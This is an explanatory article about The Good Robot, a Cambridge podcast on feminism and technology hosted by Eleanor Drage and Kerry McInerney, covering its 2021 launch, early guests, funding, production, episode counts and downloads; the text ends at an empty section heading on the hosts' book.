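# The Good Robot podcast: its founding, hosts and home at Cambridge

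## What is The Good Robot, and how did it begin?

The Good Robot is a podcast about feminism and technology, launched on 1 June 2021 by Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, two researchers at the University of Cambridge. They ask scholars, activists and people from the technology industry what good technology is, whether it is possible, and how feminism can help us work towards it. New episodes were still coming out in November 2026, according to the podcast's feed listing (University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, *The Good Robot*). The podcast is separate from Good Robot, a four-part series about AI that Julia Longoria made for Vox's Unexplainable feed (WNYC, *Julia Longoria Presents Good Robot*, 2025).

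### The launch

*The Good Robot* launched on 1 June 2021 with a trailer and four episodes. Goodpods' directory page *The Good Robot* gives that date for the trailer and the interviews with Anita Williams, Priya Goswami and N. Katherine Hayles, and the listing for The Good Robot's *Buddhism and AI Ethics with The Venerable Tenzin Priyadarshi* (2021) has the same date. In *Feminist AI 101 with Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth*, the hosts of Radical AI, another podcast on technology and power, said the new show had launched "yesterday, June 1st" and already had four episodes out. They also disclosed that they would soon be guests on it.

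In the three-minute trailer for The Good Robot, Drage and McInerney introduced themselves as research associates at Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies who also worked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), the university's AI research centre. McInerney wanted the podcast's conversations to be for everyone, so that nobody would miss out on the debate about technologies shaping their lives. She added that these technologies are often less new than they look, because they can build on much older histories of inequality and exclusion. Drage said it is easy to feel frightened about the future of technology. She hoped the podcast would help listeners find a way between "naive techno-optimism, and fearful techno-pessimism" by telling them about both the harm new tools do and the people working against it.

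The third question has changed a little. In the trailer it was "what does feminism have to say about it?", and it later became how feminism can help us work towards good technology. Drage had already asked Williams in the first episode how we might work towards good technology, so the change was mostly in wording.

Gates Cambridge's *Why technology needs feminism* (2024) places the podcast's founding during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Academic Podcasting*, a guide for other researchers, Hernandes, McInerney and Drage wrote that in 2021 they could never have imagined the podcast would become a multi-year project and a key way of sharing their research.

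### Feminism, and the "good robot" as a provocation

In the trailer, Drage called feminism a "common sense response" to imbalances of social power that still kill people and expose others to violence and discrimination. Feminism, she said, "always asks questions about power". She defined it in almost the same way to Radical AI, adding that it consists of many intertwined movements around the world, some of them shamefully exclusive. McInerney's definition was more openly political. Her feminism aims to overhaul a world that is sexist, racist, ableist, homophobic, capitalist and centred on prisons. She also warned against treating feminism as a neutral good, because many feminist movements have been racist or hostile to trans people, and some still are.

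For both hosts, the word covers much more than the position of women. They rely on intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how gender, race, class, disability and other categories shape one another, so that nobody can understand one of them alone or simply add them up. McInerney, who is mixed-race, explained it with a story about driving. She had learned never to sound her horn, for fear of violence on the road, and had always thought of this as something women learn. Then a white female friend who was driving her sounded the horn without hesitating, and McInerney realised that her own fear had also been about race.

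The podcast's name is "a provocation rather than a statement", McInerney said in the same interview. According to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology*, the name is meant to make people question whether good technology is possible and whose idea of "good" prevails when they discuss it. It also invites guests to imagine other ways of making things.

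Drage illustrated the difference with a British passport-photo checker. It had worked for her, letting her submit her photo online and saving her a trip and a fee of about eight pounds. But she said the software is half as good at identifying the faces of Black women as those of white men, though she gave no source for the figure. The overall success rate might satisfy someone who asks only whether the checker works. McInerney asked instead "who does it work for", and why. She argued that companies declare a product accurate enough to sell, and that the people it fails are nearly always those society has already marginalized.

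The photo checker's problem may be its accuracy for particular groups, which engineers could fix with better data. The hosts' other examples are harder to fix in this way. McInerney talked about predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. In 2013, she said, the FBI explained that such tools would not try to predict domestic violence, because these were "crimes of passion". She thought this was misogynistic, but she wanted people to question predictive policing altogether, not to conclude that the software should get better at spotting domestic violence. Drage objected in a similar way to voice software at Germany's migration office, which checks whether an asylum seeker's accent fits the place they say they come from. In her view, the system helps to create an idea of what an asylum seeker sounds like. If the hosts are right about such cases,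 a system could be perfectly accurate and still be bad, and sometimes the right response is to refuse to use it.

They have kept asking whether anything passes the test. In April 2024 they discussed with interviewer Ben Byford whether good technology is possible and why technology is political, according to AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2024). In an episode of The Good Robot about their book of the same name, they argued that good technology is "always complicit". Their examples included a blood glucose monitor, a water purifier and, at McInerney's suggestion, knitting needles.

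### The hosts before 2021

Drage worked in business before moving into academic work on AI. She started out in financial technology and then co-founded an e-commerce company, according to *The Good Robot Podcast*, the podcast's launch page from Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies (POLIS). The company sold Spanish ham online, according to her biography for The Machine Ethics Podcast's *87. Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney*. In 2019 she took a joint doctorate from the universities of Bologna and Granada. She did it as a researcher on GRACE, an EU-funded project on how Europe produces "cultures of gender equality", and helped to develop an app that brought feminist ideas to the public. She later told Goswami that a "feminist app" is very hard to make because no single message appeals to every kind of feminist. The team therefore filled theirs with many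 different quotations.

McInerney appears as Kerry Mackereth in the credits and transcripts of the early episodes; The Good Robot's *About Us* page gives Mackereth as her birth name. She went to Cambridge as a Gates Scholar in 2017 and wrote her doctorate there in multi-disciplinary gender studies, on hunger strikes by women in prisons and immigration detention centres. She treated the strikes as violent protests and asked how they complicate theories of political violence. She had also studied how ideas about race shape the gender of AI characters in science-fiction film and television. By the launch, POLIS noted, she was working on AI in policing and on the "Yellow Peril", an old racist fear of East Asia, in present-day talk about AI.

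### The first four episodes

The trailer advertised both people who make technology and its biggest critics as guests. The first four guests, none of whom introduced themselves as an engineer, were a specialist in online abuse, a Buddhist monk, a filmmaker who had built an app, and a professor of literature.

Anita Williams, in The Good Robot's *Countering Online Sex Abuse with Anita Williams*, was closest to the industry. She had spent about four years fighting online abuse, including a period in Google's legal department, where her work included child sexual abuse investigations, fraud and political advertising, and was now taking a master's degree in technology policy at Cambridge. She described how abusers hide illegal images in harmless-looking services such as document storage, and how live streaming makes the problem worse because the material can vanish within a second of appearing.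 Much of the conversation was about the people who review this material. Many are contractors without proper psychological support or any prospect of promotion, so they burn out and leave, and their replacements may not know what to expect.

Williams doubted that good technology can exist "objectively and practically". She thought platforms are only as good as the people on them, and that the best anyone can do is keep working towards safety. She illustrated the "who does it work for" problem with her own family, who come from Sierra Leone. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa understand her father better than her mother, who asks Williams to "talk to the box for me" whenever she is home. To fix this, Williams thought companies should collect more representative data, with people's consent.

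The second guest on The Good Robot, Tenzin Priyadarshi, runs a centre for ethics named after the Dalai Lama at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The hosts asked him about Buddhism where they would normally ask what feminism means to a guest, and feminism comes up only in the standard introduction. This shows that they meant the podcast to include a wide range of perspectives. The episode probably still counts as feminist because it is about who decides what a technology is for and which values they build into it.

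Priyadarshi said that technology companies do a lot of virtue signalling about ethics, but usually release a product first and make amends once something goes wrong. When a product spreads quickly, so does the damage, so he wanted ethics considered at the design stage. He accepted the use of measurement, but said that people who trust only numbers end up working only on what they can count, and neglect things like kindness and civic trust. He also asks carmakers which of two motorcyclists a self-driving car should hit if it must swerve to avoid an obstacle and only one of them is wearing a helmet. He said that people in many Western countries choose the rider with the helmet, who has more protection, while people in Asian countries choose the one without, because it seems wrong to punish the person who followed the rules. His account of these answers is anecdotal, but it fits the podcast's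 question about whose idea of good a machine should follow.

Priya Goswami, an Indian filmmaker then living in Hong Kong, had the most practical answers. She had campaigned against female genital cutting for about ten years. She and Aarefa Johari had made Mumkin, an app that uses AI to let people rehearse difficult conversations about the practice, for example with a mother who had it done to them. Drage had already named Mumkin on Radical AI as a technology she would definitely call feminist.

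In The Good Robot's *Feminist App Design with Priya Goswami*, Goswami said that a decision as small as the login screen took six months of debate. She wanted people to be able to use the app anonymously, but she knew that husbands and relatives sometimes monitor women's phones and could read the conversations if there were no login. The team settled on a username and password. When the contractors asked whether the app should collect phone numbers or have access to cameras and folders, Goswami refused, appalled that anyone could do this so easily. She also ruled out quick logins through Google or Facebook. Some people saw the login page, assumed that the app was harvesting their data, and stayed away. Goswami also paid attention to the app's language. She asked why designers call people "users" when they could call them "participants", and she put "woman" before "man" on her forms. Survivors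 who felt that female genital cutting had not affected them could say so in the app, although Goswami regards it as gender-based violence.

N. Katherine Hayles, the fourth guest, said she had been a feminist for half a century, and had spent most of her career working on literature, science and technology. She told The Good Robot that thinking and acting are now spread across people and machines, so ideals such as self-reliance serve us badly. She said a good relationship between humans and technology puts human welfare and equity first and is also good for the planet. She stressed embodiment, the fact that every thinking system has some kind of body. AI systems have bodies very unlike ours, but people forget this and imagine a human-like mind inside them. She thought feminism helps here because feminist scholars have shown that treating intellect as separate from the body, and superior to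 it, has typically been a masculine habit.

Hayles and Williams differed on regulation. Williams feared that heavy rules would stifle the exchange of ideas, and hoped that involving more outsiders in companies' self-governance would make such rules less necessary. Hayles wanted laws, pointing out that a person who has a photo taken for a driving licence has not agreed to let the police search it with face recognition. The hosts did not try to settle the disagreement, and four guests are too few to show where feminists in general stand.

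Like Priyadarshi, Hayles thought that ethics has to be part of a design from the beginning. She advised humanities scholars who want some influence over design to visit engineers' labs and ask questions, rather than expect engineers to come to them. She also told them to accept that some of their suggestions will be useless because they lack the technical knowledge. Drage replied that the engineers she and McInerney were working with were keen to have these conversations, and that their supposed lack of interest was "a complete myth".

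## Which parts of Cambridge have housed it, and who has paid for it?

Two Cambridge research centres have housed The Good Robot. Drage and McInerney started it while they worked at the Centre for Gender Studies, and both have since moved to CFI, which was involved in their research from the start. The podcast's acknowledged funders are Christina Gaw, who also paid for the hosts' first posts, and Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation whose grant supports their later research at CFI. No budget for the podcast itself appears to be public.

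### Two centres and a joint project

The Centre for Gender Studies researches and teaches gender across several disciplines. The Leverhulme Trust awarded the grant to set up CFI. When it did, the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering explained that computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists at CFI would study the technical, practical and philosophical questions that AI raises. CFI is now one of three research centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity. CFI's executive director is Rachel Adams, and its academic director is Stephen Cave, who also co-directs the institute, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

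The podcast came out of the Gender and Technology project, which the two centres ran together. Cave headed the project with its principal investigator, Jude Browne, the director of the Centre for Gender Studies. Drage and McInerney were its postdoctoral researchers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence dates the project from October 2020 to October 2022, while the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project* dates it from September 2020 to September 2022. On either dating, the podcast began less than a year into the two-year project.

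The project was meant to turn scholarship into practical tools that AI companies could use to make their products more equitable, and to inform gender studies with what the researchers learned about how companies work. The researchers started from the view that people wrongly think AI is neutral and fairer than human judgement. They argued that using AI to reduce inequality might make things worse, because AI can reproduce and intensify the inequalities around it. They also wanted to know who makes AI and how the make-up of that workforce affects its design.

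Drage led a group of computer science students who built one of the tools. It shows what is wrong with the logic of hiring software that claims to work out someone's personality from their face. It is probably the "Personal Ambiguator", listed as a 2022 student project on the University of Cambridge's page about student group projects, *Centre for Gender Studies*.

The project was friendlier to the AI industry than the podcast sometimes is. The Centre for Gender Studies hoped the research would help industry partners benefit from AI's "immense potential" while limiting the harm it might do. The Centre thus assumed that companies can build better AI, which the podcast treats as an open question.

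### The unnamed company

The hosts have worked in industry at a large technology company that they have not named. Eleanor Drage used feminist and anti-racist theory to help resolve AI ethics issues at "a major technology multinational", according to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' page *Dr Eleanor Drage*.

This is probably the company where the researchers interviewed AI practitioners and other staff in 2020 and 2021. *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, which came out of that study and lists Gaw as a funder, describes it only as a major AI company. The researchers wanted to know which ethical problems the staff thought most pressing, because hardly anyone asks them. They also used the interviews to study who takes responsibility for AI products. One difficulty they found was that businesses and their AI systems keep changing, so any division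 of responsibility has to change with them. Another was that engineers need some incentive to do mundane maintenance.

Keeping a company anonymous is normal in interview research and may well have made its staff more willing to talk. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company changed anything on the researchers' advice.

### Christina Gaw's funding

Gaw funded the Gender and Technology project, and the hosts' job title was Christina Gaw Postdoctoral Research Associate. In their accounts of the project, both centres credit only Gaw with funding it. Neither gives the size of the gift or mentions money from the multinational.

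The podcast was an official part of the project from its launch, so Gaw was paying the hosts' salaries while they made the first episodes. The Centre for Gender Studies also credits Gaw with making the podcast possible, but does not say whether Gaw funded only the hosts' time or also costs such as editing and equipment.

The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies marked the end of the project on 3 November 2023, about a year after it formally finished, with a two-hour event at the Old Divinity School in St John's College. The event celebrated the podcast and launched the project's book, *Feminist AI*. The advertised speakers were Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft, Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT and Lauren Klein of Emory University. D'Ignazio and Klein wrote *Data Feminism* together, and D'Ignazio had already been a guest on the podcast. Afterwards the centre thanked "our donor", presumably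 Gaw, without giving a name.

### Stiftung Mercator and Desirable Digitalisation

By the time of that event, both hosts were working on a much larger project, Desirable Digitalisation, a collaboration between the universities of Cambridge and Bonn led by Cave and the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel. Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation with its headquarters in the Ruhr, pays for it. The foundation's aims include strengthening democracy, tackling climate change and addressing the effects of digitisation on society.

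The University of Bonn's *Researching Ethical AI* (2022) gives the grant's official total as €3.8 million for both universities. The University of Cambridge put its own share, €1.9 million, in a headline on the same day, 9 February 2022. In the Cambridge announcement, CFI receives "nearly two million Euros" out of a package of close to €4 million, so the two universities seem to have split the money about equally.

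The project asks how AI affects fundamental rights and values, and how to design it so that it is just and sustainable. Its researchers began while the European Commission was negotiating the AI Act, an EU law that the Commission hoped would make AI more "trustworthy" and "human-centric", and they wanted to find out what such words should mean in practice. Desirable Digitalisation's *About* divides the work into three parts:

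- The Bonn team studies how different cultures' ideas of what a human being is shape the kind of digital technology they want, with partners in Asia and Africa.
- The Cambridge team studies how past injustices influence today's technologies, and how those technologies affect fundamental rights.
- Both teams work with the AI industry on design and teaching materials.

Bonn originally described only two parts, because it counted the more theoretical work at the two universities as one part. It said the core team had seventeen researchers. Desirable Digitalisation also lists two partner organisations: Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab, which measures AI's environmental impact, and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which connects policymakers with researchers.

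The Cambridge announcement named both hosts and mentioned their podcast. McInerney was to study the relationship between AI and anti-Asian racism, and Drage the use of AI in hiring and managing staff. Drage later moved on to the AI Act. According to Desirable Digitalisation's *Rethinking Desirable AI*, her team has been developing a toolkit with an industry partner, Ammagamma, to guide developers of "high-risk" AI through the checks the law requires. The toolkit continues the Gender and Technology project's aim of giving companies something they can use.

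Bonn announced Desirable Digitalisation as a five-year project starting in April 2022, so it should end in March 2027. The Center for Science and Thought's *Call for Applications* (2025) offered a fellowship on the project in Bonn until March 2027, with a possible extension to August 2027.

### What the grants paid for

Stiftung Mercator funded a research project with many other researchers and purposes, and the grant announcements list no money for the podcast. Neither the €3.8 million nor the €1.9 million figure should therefore be described as the podcast's grant. Cambridge mentioned The Good Robot only when introducing Drage and McInerney.

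Still, the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies describes the podcast as "made possible by the generous funding of Stiftung Mercator" and, before that, by Gaw. The simplest explanation is that Stiftung Mercator helps pay for the hosts' posts and they make the podcast as part of their work. It may also pay for production, but the acknowledgement gives no amount or breakdown.

The podcast may also have earned a little from advertising. The Apple Podcasts descriptions of at least four episodes from 2024 mention an advertisement for another podcast, What Next: TBD. This could have been a paid placement or an exchange of publicity between the two shows.

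### From Gender Studies to CFI

The hosts moved gradually between the two centres, having worked with CFI from the start. Desirable Digitalisation began about six months before the Gender and Technology project ended, and Cambridge already counted both hosts as part of the CFI team when it announced the new grant. At the launch, Drage was also affiliated with Darwin College and McInerney with St John's, according to POLIS.

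When *Feminist AI* came out in 2023, CFI listed Drage as a Senior Research Fellow and McInerney as a Research Fellow. By 29 May 2024, McInerney was also a Senior Research Fellow, according to the University of Glasgow's *Kerry McInerney* (2024).

Their 2026 biographies still list both as Senior Research Fellows at CFI. McInerney co-leads CFI's work on the global politics of AI and teaches on its two master's programmes in AI ethics, according to CSaP's *Dr Kerry McInerney*. Drage co-directs CFI's programme on AI, narratives and justice, and is a co-investigator on Desirable Digitalisation, according to *Eleanor Drage*, a speaker profile from the Berlin conference re:publica. The University of Cambridge's *Eleanor Drage* also lists Drage as a bye-fellow and tutor at Gonville & Caius College.

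*Eleanor Drage*, a profile by the speaker agency Speakers Corner, also calls Drage an assistant professor and the leader of a €1.9 million AI ethics initiative. The sum matches Cambridge's share of the Mercator grant, but Cave and Gabriel lead that project as a whole. The university's own profile of Drage, the better source on both points, mentions neither the professorship nor the leadership.

The podcast's listings are out of date. In November 2026 the podcast app Moon FM still listed the Centre for Gender Studies as the author and described the hosts as Christina Gaw postdoctoral researchers. CFI's podcast page still presents the show as part of the Gender and Technology project. In May 2026 AIhub listed CFI as the hosts' current employer and the Centre for Gender Studies as their previous one. However, it called them research associates, a more junior title than the ones they held.

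Other listings do not mention the university. Apple Podcasts credits only Drage and McInerney, and the copyright line on Podstatus, a podcast-tracking site, is "© 2025 The Good Robot". This suggests the show has some identity separate from the two centres, but it does not establish whether the hosts or the university own the recordings.

### Editorial independence

No public evidence shows that Cambridge, Gaw or Stiftung Mercator has ever chosen a guest or asked for changes to an episode, but no published agreement seems to prevent them from doing so. The hosts' independence therefore depends on ordinary academic freedom and their own judgement.

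It helps that neither acknowledged funder is a technology company. Stiftung Mercator has views on technology and society, and a podcast about power, inequality and AI fits them well. But the hosts' trailer set out these themes about eight months before the foundation's grant was announced, so the foundation probably backed interests the hosts already had.

The unnamed multinational is more awkward because Drage and McInerney studied its staff, and Drage advised on its ethical problems, while they were starting a podcast that criticises large technology companies. They may have treated it like any other company, but listeners cannot check because they do not know which company it is.

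The hosts also interview their own colleagues. An early guest was Kanta Dihal, then a senior research fellow at CFI, who went on to co-lead Desirable Digitalisation. Later guests included Amy Gaeta and Aisha Sobey, both of CFI, according to The Good Robot's episode list. The episode descriptions disclosed all three affiliations. But of the eleven episodes released between 21 April and 10 November 2026, only one has a description that places the guest at Cambridge.

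That guest was Raphael Hernandes, a journalist and doctoral researcher who spoke to Drage about far-right Facebook groups. The description mentions his Cambridge research and his work for The Guardian. It leaves out that he and Drage are both researchers on a Desirable Digitalisation project about how journalists cover AI, so the podcast's current funder also supports their joint work. This does not make the interview unreliable, but a short disclosure in the episode notes would cover the connection.

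## How is an episode made, and how has the output changed?

The Hernandes interview lasts just under 28 minutes, and most episodes are about that long or a little longer. Of the latest 25 episodes listed in January 2026 on Buzzsprout, which hosts the podcast's audio, all but one lasted between 25 and 40 minutes. The exception was a 23-minute conversation with Jill Walker Rettberg about machine vision.

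The interviews open in much the same way. One host welcomes listeners with the guiding questions and the other introduces the guest. They ask what brought the guest to feminism and technology, and soon after, whether good technology is possible. Then they take turns asking about the guest's work. The Centre for Gender Studies promises a full transcript and a reading list for every episode on the podcast's website. The reading lists vary widely in length. In 2026, the physicist Elisabetta Matsumoto's had two entries and the public health scholar Chelsey Carter's had twenty, including one duplicate.

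Regular listeners to The Good Robot know to expect a question about good technology. Louise Hickman, a deaf Cambridge researcher who studies live captioning, had listened to other episodes the night before recording *The Politics of Captions with Louise Hickman*. Hickman was "kind of dreading it" because people always ask a similar question about good captions. The usual answer is speed and efficiency, but Hickman was more inclined to defend slowness and human error. A stenographer once typed "Darth Vader" when a student said "Max Weber". Hickman argued that a person's mistakes make sense in context, while automatic captions tend to miss names, accents and local knowledge.

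### An interview from beginning to end

The Good Robot's interview with Kanta Dihal, recorded in 2021, shows how the guiding questions shape a conversation. Dihal, the hosts' colleague at CFI, was running a project on the stories people tell about AI in different parts of the world and how to "decolonise" them.

Dihal called it a "million dollar question" whether technology can be good, and answered yes. Her clearest example was medicine, which now prevents many infant deaths. But she said medicine often does the most harm in its early stages, when researchers experiment on people, test a treatment only on men, or offer it only to those who can pay. Medicine tends to improve because people resist these harms. Dihal wanted both the finished technology and the process of developing it to be good.

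McInerney asked why stories matter to this process. Dihal replied that expectations of AI come largely from old science fiction by white men in Britain and North America. She said companies from the same countries now export AI along with these stories, and people elsewhere may find the future they are offered imperialist or sexist. She used "decolonising AI" to mean removing these imperialist ways of thinking from the technology, which requires taking apart the stories too.

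Drage then asked for "global perspectives" on AI, which Dihal preferred to call local. She said the robot apocalypse is also a local story, although people in the English-speaking West rarely notice this. She argued that older philosophies in Japan and China treat humans as one kind of intelligence among many, so an intelligent machine need not be a rival for supremacy.

This reminded Drage of "situated knowledges", the feminist idea that everyone knows the world from a particular position, and she used it to ask what feminism meant to Dihal. Dihal said her work was intersectional and complained that much of AI ethics still treats gender on its own, sometimes as little more than a matter of "women in tech". When McInerney asked how this affected her research, Dihal gave the example of stories about care robots, which are popular in Japan and South Korea and sound benign. She saw in them an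 assumption that machines can replace work usually done by women. She also questioned the standard justification, a shortage of carers for an ageing population. She said plenty of people in the world could do the work, but these countries do not consider them suitable.

The hosts were warm and did not challenge any of this. They could have asked whether a country might want care robots for reasons other than racism, or whether Japanese and Chinese attitudes to AI are really so uniform. Instead, Drage asked for Dihal's favourite stories, which included Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous*, about an intelligent weapon working out its gender identity. Drage, whose doctorate was on science fiction by women, added the Italian writer Roberta Rambelli, who published under names such as Rocky Docson and Hunk Hanover. The questions help a specialist explain an idea to outsiders and connect it with feminism,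 but they do much less to test whether the idea is right.

### Who writes the transcripts?

Drage wrote all the transcripts, at least until the Hickman interview. McInerney told Hickman that she is dyslexic and finds it very hard to turn sounds into written words. Drage was never sure whether to keep the "ums". A clean text is easier to read, but hesitations can show that a speaker is nervous or hedging.

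The transcript of *Hot Take: Does AI Know How You Feel?*, an October 2024 episode, looks different. It does not name the speakers, sentences break off in odd places, and some words are plainly wrong. Software probably produced at least the first draft. The page ends with a stray note to Drage, a request for readings on feminism and objectivity.

More recently, the podcast has credited an editor, Meibel Dabodabo, in ten of the eleven episode notes from 21 April to 10 November 2026.

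### The Hot Takes

In 2023 the hosts introduced the Hot Take, in which they talk to each other about a current issue. AIhub presented it as a new format on 9 June and linked to a filmed version on YouTube. Planned subjects included ChatGPT, "sexy fembots" in Hollywood films, and why the hosts think predictive policing is a scam.

They began with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. In March 2023 the institute asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It argued that the labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and that society needed time to adapt. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Popular Science published *There's a glaring issue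 with the AI moratorium letter*.

The hosts were unconvinced. According to the notes for The Good Robot's *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'*, they had four objections:

- Calling large language models "foundational" makes them seem inevitable.
- Talk of an AI "race" is dangerous.
- Long-term harms from AI get far more attention than immediate ones.
- Race and gender influence which dangers people count as existential.

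The second objection is closer to the letter's position than it sounds, since the signatories also wanted the labs to stop racing. The disagreement is about priorities. The episode's subtitle is "Doomsday or Distraction?", and the letter is a distraction only if worrying about future AI leaves less time, money or political will for people whom AI is harming now. That may well happen, but the claim needs evidence. A pause might also have given regulators time to deal with the immediate harms.

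The hosts later re-uploaded the episode to correct their description of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, as a founder of the institute. He is associated with it but did not found it.

### From a paper to an episode

"Does AI Know How You Feel?" is a Hot Take that works more like an interview. Drage asked McInerney about her research on emotion recognition, software whose makers claim it can detect what people feel, usually from their faces. McInerney and the AI ethicist Os Keyes had just published *The Infopolitics of Feeling* (2024) in the journal New Media & Society, with funding from Stiftung Mercator.

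The paper is a close reading of *Girl Decoded*, the autobiography of Rana el Kaliouby. She is an Egyptian-born computer scientist who co-founded Affectiva, once the best-known company in the field. McInerney and Keyes argue that this technology treats some ways of showing emotion as correct, and that people have long used such standards to decide who counts as fully human. In their reading, el Kaliouby presents herself as the ideal feeling person and contrasts herself with the stereotypes of the unfeeling autistic person and the "inscrutable Oriental", whom the technology is supposed to cure.

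On the podcast, McInerney first explained how she came to the subject. In 2020, companies were making big claims about emotion recognition. People were also arguing about race with great emotion during that year's Black Lives Matter and Stop Asian Hate protests, and she started to think about how the two were connected.

She then explained why the software is unreliable. Much of it is based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that there are six basic emotions, each with its own recognisable expression. McInerney has a friend who stands through concerts with his arms crossed, never smiling. If he hadn't warned her about this before they went to see Lorde, she would have thought he was hating it.

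The history came from Kyla Schuller's *The Biopolitics of Feeling*, which describes scientists who ranked races by how they felt and expressed emotion. Some claimed that Chinese people had little physical feeling and so made good labourers. This claim was convenient when the use of indentured Chinese and Indian workers was expanding.

Drage told a story about a former colleague who refused to smile in a group photograph for their funder, the European Commission, because the project had serious problems. The others were very uncomfortable, and the picture was unusable. McInerney compared this with companies that blame a person's face when their software cannot read it.

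The rest of the conversation was about Affectiva. McInerney said that el Kaliouby had trained her first model on a set of expressions from Simon Baron-Cohen, a Cambridge professor. Many autistic advocates reject his description of autism as an "extreme male brain". Keyes had noticed that no autistic person seems to speak for themselves in the book. When the software did badly in China, el Kaliouby decided that people were hiding their reactions from others in the room, so her team tested them alone. McInerney accepted that social norms differ, but she also recognized the old stereotype of the unreadable Chinese face in el Kaliouby's explanation.

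El Kaliouby's explanation could also have been a sensible guess about why a test had failed. Listeners cannot easily judge this because the hosts paraphrased her book instead of reading from it. McInerney also advised listeners not to buy the book.

The episode goes further than the paper's method can support by itself. A close reading of an autobiography can show how a founder thought about her product and the people it was for, but not how often the software is wrong. On the software's accuracy, McInerney relied on the criticism of Ekman and on the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that she said had called these tools pseudoscience. She said emotion recognition was her prime example of a technology she would like to see banned completely. She added that Affectiva soon dropped its plans to help autistic people and turned to marketing, where the money was. At the end, she asked listeners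 to write in if they had ever seen a good use of emotion recognition.

The conversation is far easier to follow than the paper's abstract, which relies on a second theorist, Colin Koopman, whom the hosts left out. Listeners could read the paper for free, and the reading list includes Schuller's book and three other works on race, disability and emotion.

### How often, and how many?

According to the podcast's description, the hosts invite scholars, activists and people from industry "each week", but in 2026 they have mostly released an episode every two weeks. Audible lists episodes from 10 February, 24 February and 26 March, and Moon FM lists one every two weeks from 21 April to 30 June. Episodes resumed on 1 September after a nine-week break, with another gap of four weeks between 29 September and 27 October.

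The Good Robot had 111 episodes on Buzzsprout in January 2026 and 125 on radio.de after the release of 29 September. Episodes on 27 October and 10 November brought the total to 127. That count may include the trailer, and it would be one higher if the podcast kept to its usual schedule in late November. Since starting in June 2021, the podcast has averaged slightly less than one episode a fortnight.

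Most directories give different episode counts only because they copied the feed on different days. Podstatus listed 116 episodes on 8 April, and Rephonic, a podcast database, listed 118 when the newest was from 5 May. Both counts match the dated releases exactly. Pod Engine listed 196 in June 2026, when the true figure was about 120. It might have counted some episodes twice after the hosts re-uploaded them, but the open-letter episode is the only clear example of a re-upload, and Pod Engine's count is about 76 too high.

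### The 2026 episodes

Recent episodes have been less about AI. In January, six of the 25 latest titles on Buzzsprout mentioned AI. None of the eleven titles from 21 April to 10 November did, although it comes up in some of the episode notes.

The spring episodes were mostly about who owns technology and whether it could be cheaper and simpler. Richard Bowman talked about microscopes that people can build and repair locally from openly licensed designs. Friederike von Franqué of Wikimedia Germany discussed Stockholm's publicly owned fibre network and the energy that data centres use in Frankfurt. Tara Merk argued that communities could own data centres and learn from German energy cooperatives. Dave Griffiths, who runs the non-profit Then Try This, described kayaks that turn marine data into sound so that visually impaired paddlers can follow it.

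Drage calls this kind of low-cost, community-led work "frugal tech", and argued for it in an August 2025 Guardian article headed "Enough of the billionaires and their big tech". The article was also on von Franqué's reading list. Even Matsumoto's March episode, about what knitting can teach physicists and surgeons, challenged the idea that advanced technology has to be expensive.

From the end of June the main subjects were disability and health. Michele Friedner had studied cochlear implants in India, where families can be committed for life to a company's devices and must keep them working after they become obsolete. In a two-part interview, Kelly Fritsch and Anne McGuire called for more attention to maintenance and collective care and less to "fixing" individual bodies. Cassandra Hartblay spoke about wheelchair users in badly maintained Russian cities. Carter explained that eye-controlled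 communication devices can fail people with the nerve disease ALS when nobody trains them to use the equipment. The Hartblay and Carter interviews were unusually long, at 51 and 44 minutes. Only two of the eleven episodes, Crystal Abidin's on TikTok and Hernandes's on Facebook, were mainly about social media.

Short online summaries are not always a reliable guide to what guests said. According to the podcast's own notes, Bowman "dismantles the myth that technology is neutral". According to Rephonic's machine-made summary of the same interview, he suggests that technology itself can be neutral and that the moral questions are about who owns and governs it. These are quite different answers to the podcast's main question. Rephonic also reports that the hosts ask how "ideas about justice", not feminism, can help us work towards good technology. If that wording is accurate, the third guiding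 question has changed again, at least for some guests.

Nine of the eleven notes name Drage as host and none names McInerney, but radio.de still credited both in October. Each had occasionally done interviews alone before. McInerney, for example, spoke to Helen Hester about housework and technology at a live event in London.

### Downloads

The first public milestone was 10,000 downloads, which the Centre for Gender Studies celebrated in an undated notice. The centre still called Drage and McInerney its Christina Gaw researchers, so this was probably before their project ended in autumn 2022. The page for the November 2023 event at the Old Divinity School listed over 40,000 downloads, and by February 2024 the total was over 55,000. The actual increase over those three months may have been less than 15,000, because both figures are rounded and the centre may have written the event page some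 time in advance.

The latest of these totals is nearly three years old. Rephonic shows its audience estimates only to paying customers. For free, it shows an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from 118 ratings, and a rank of 149th among technology podcasts in Colombia.

Download counts don't measure how many people listen. One enthusiast who downloads fifty episodes adds fifty to the total, and apps may automatically download episodes that nobody plays. The counts also don't measure whether people listened to the end or changed their minds about anything. They normally leave out people who watch on YouTube or only read the transcripts, including deaf readers who rely on them.

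## What has grown out of the podcast?

The podcast has led directly to one book, a collection of essays that Drage and McInerney published under its name in 2024. AIhub also republishes some of the episodes, and the hosts have recorded at least one in front of an audience. Their co-written book, *Reprogram*, covers many of the same topics but is less closely linked to the podcast. *Feminist AI* and Drage's *What If We Got AI Right?* involve some of the same people but did not come from the podcast.

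### The Bloomsbury book

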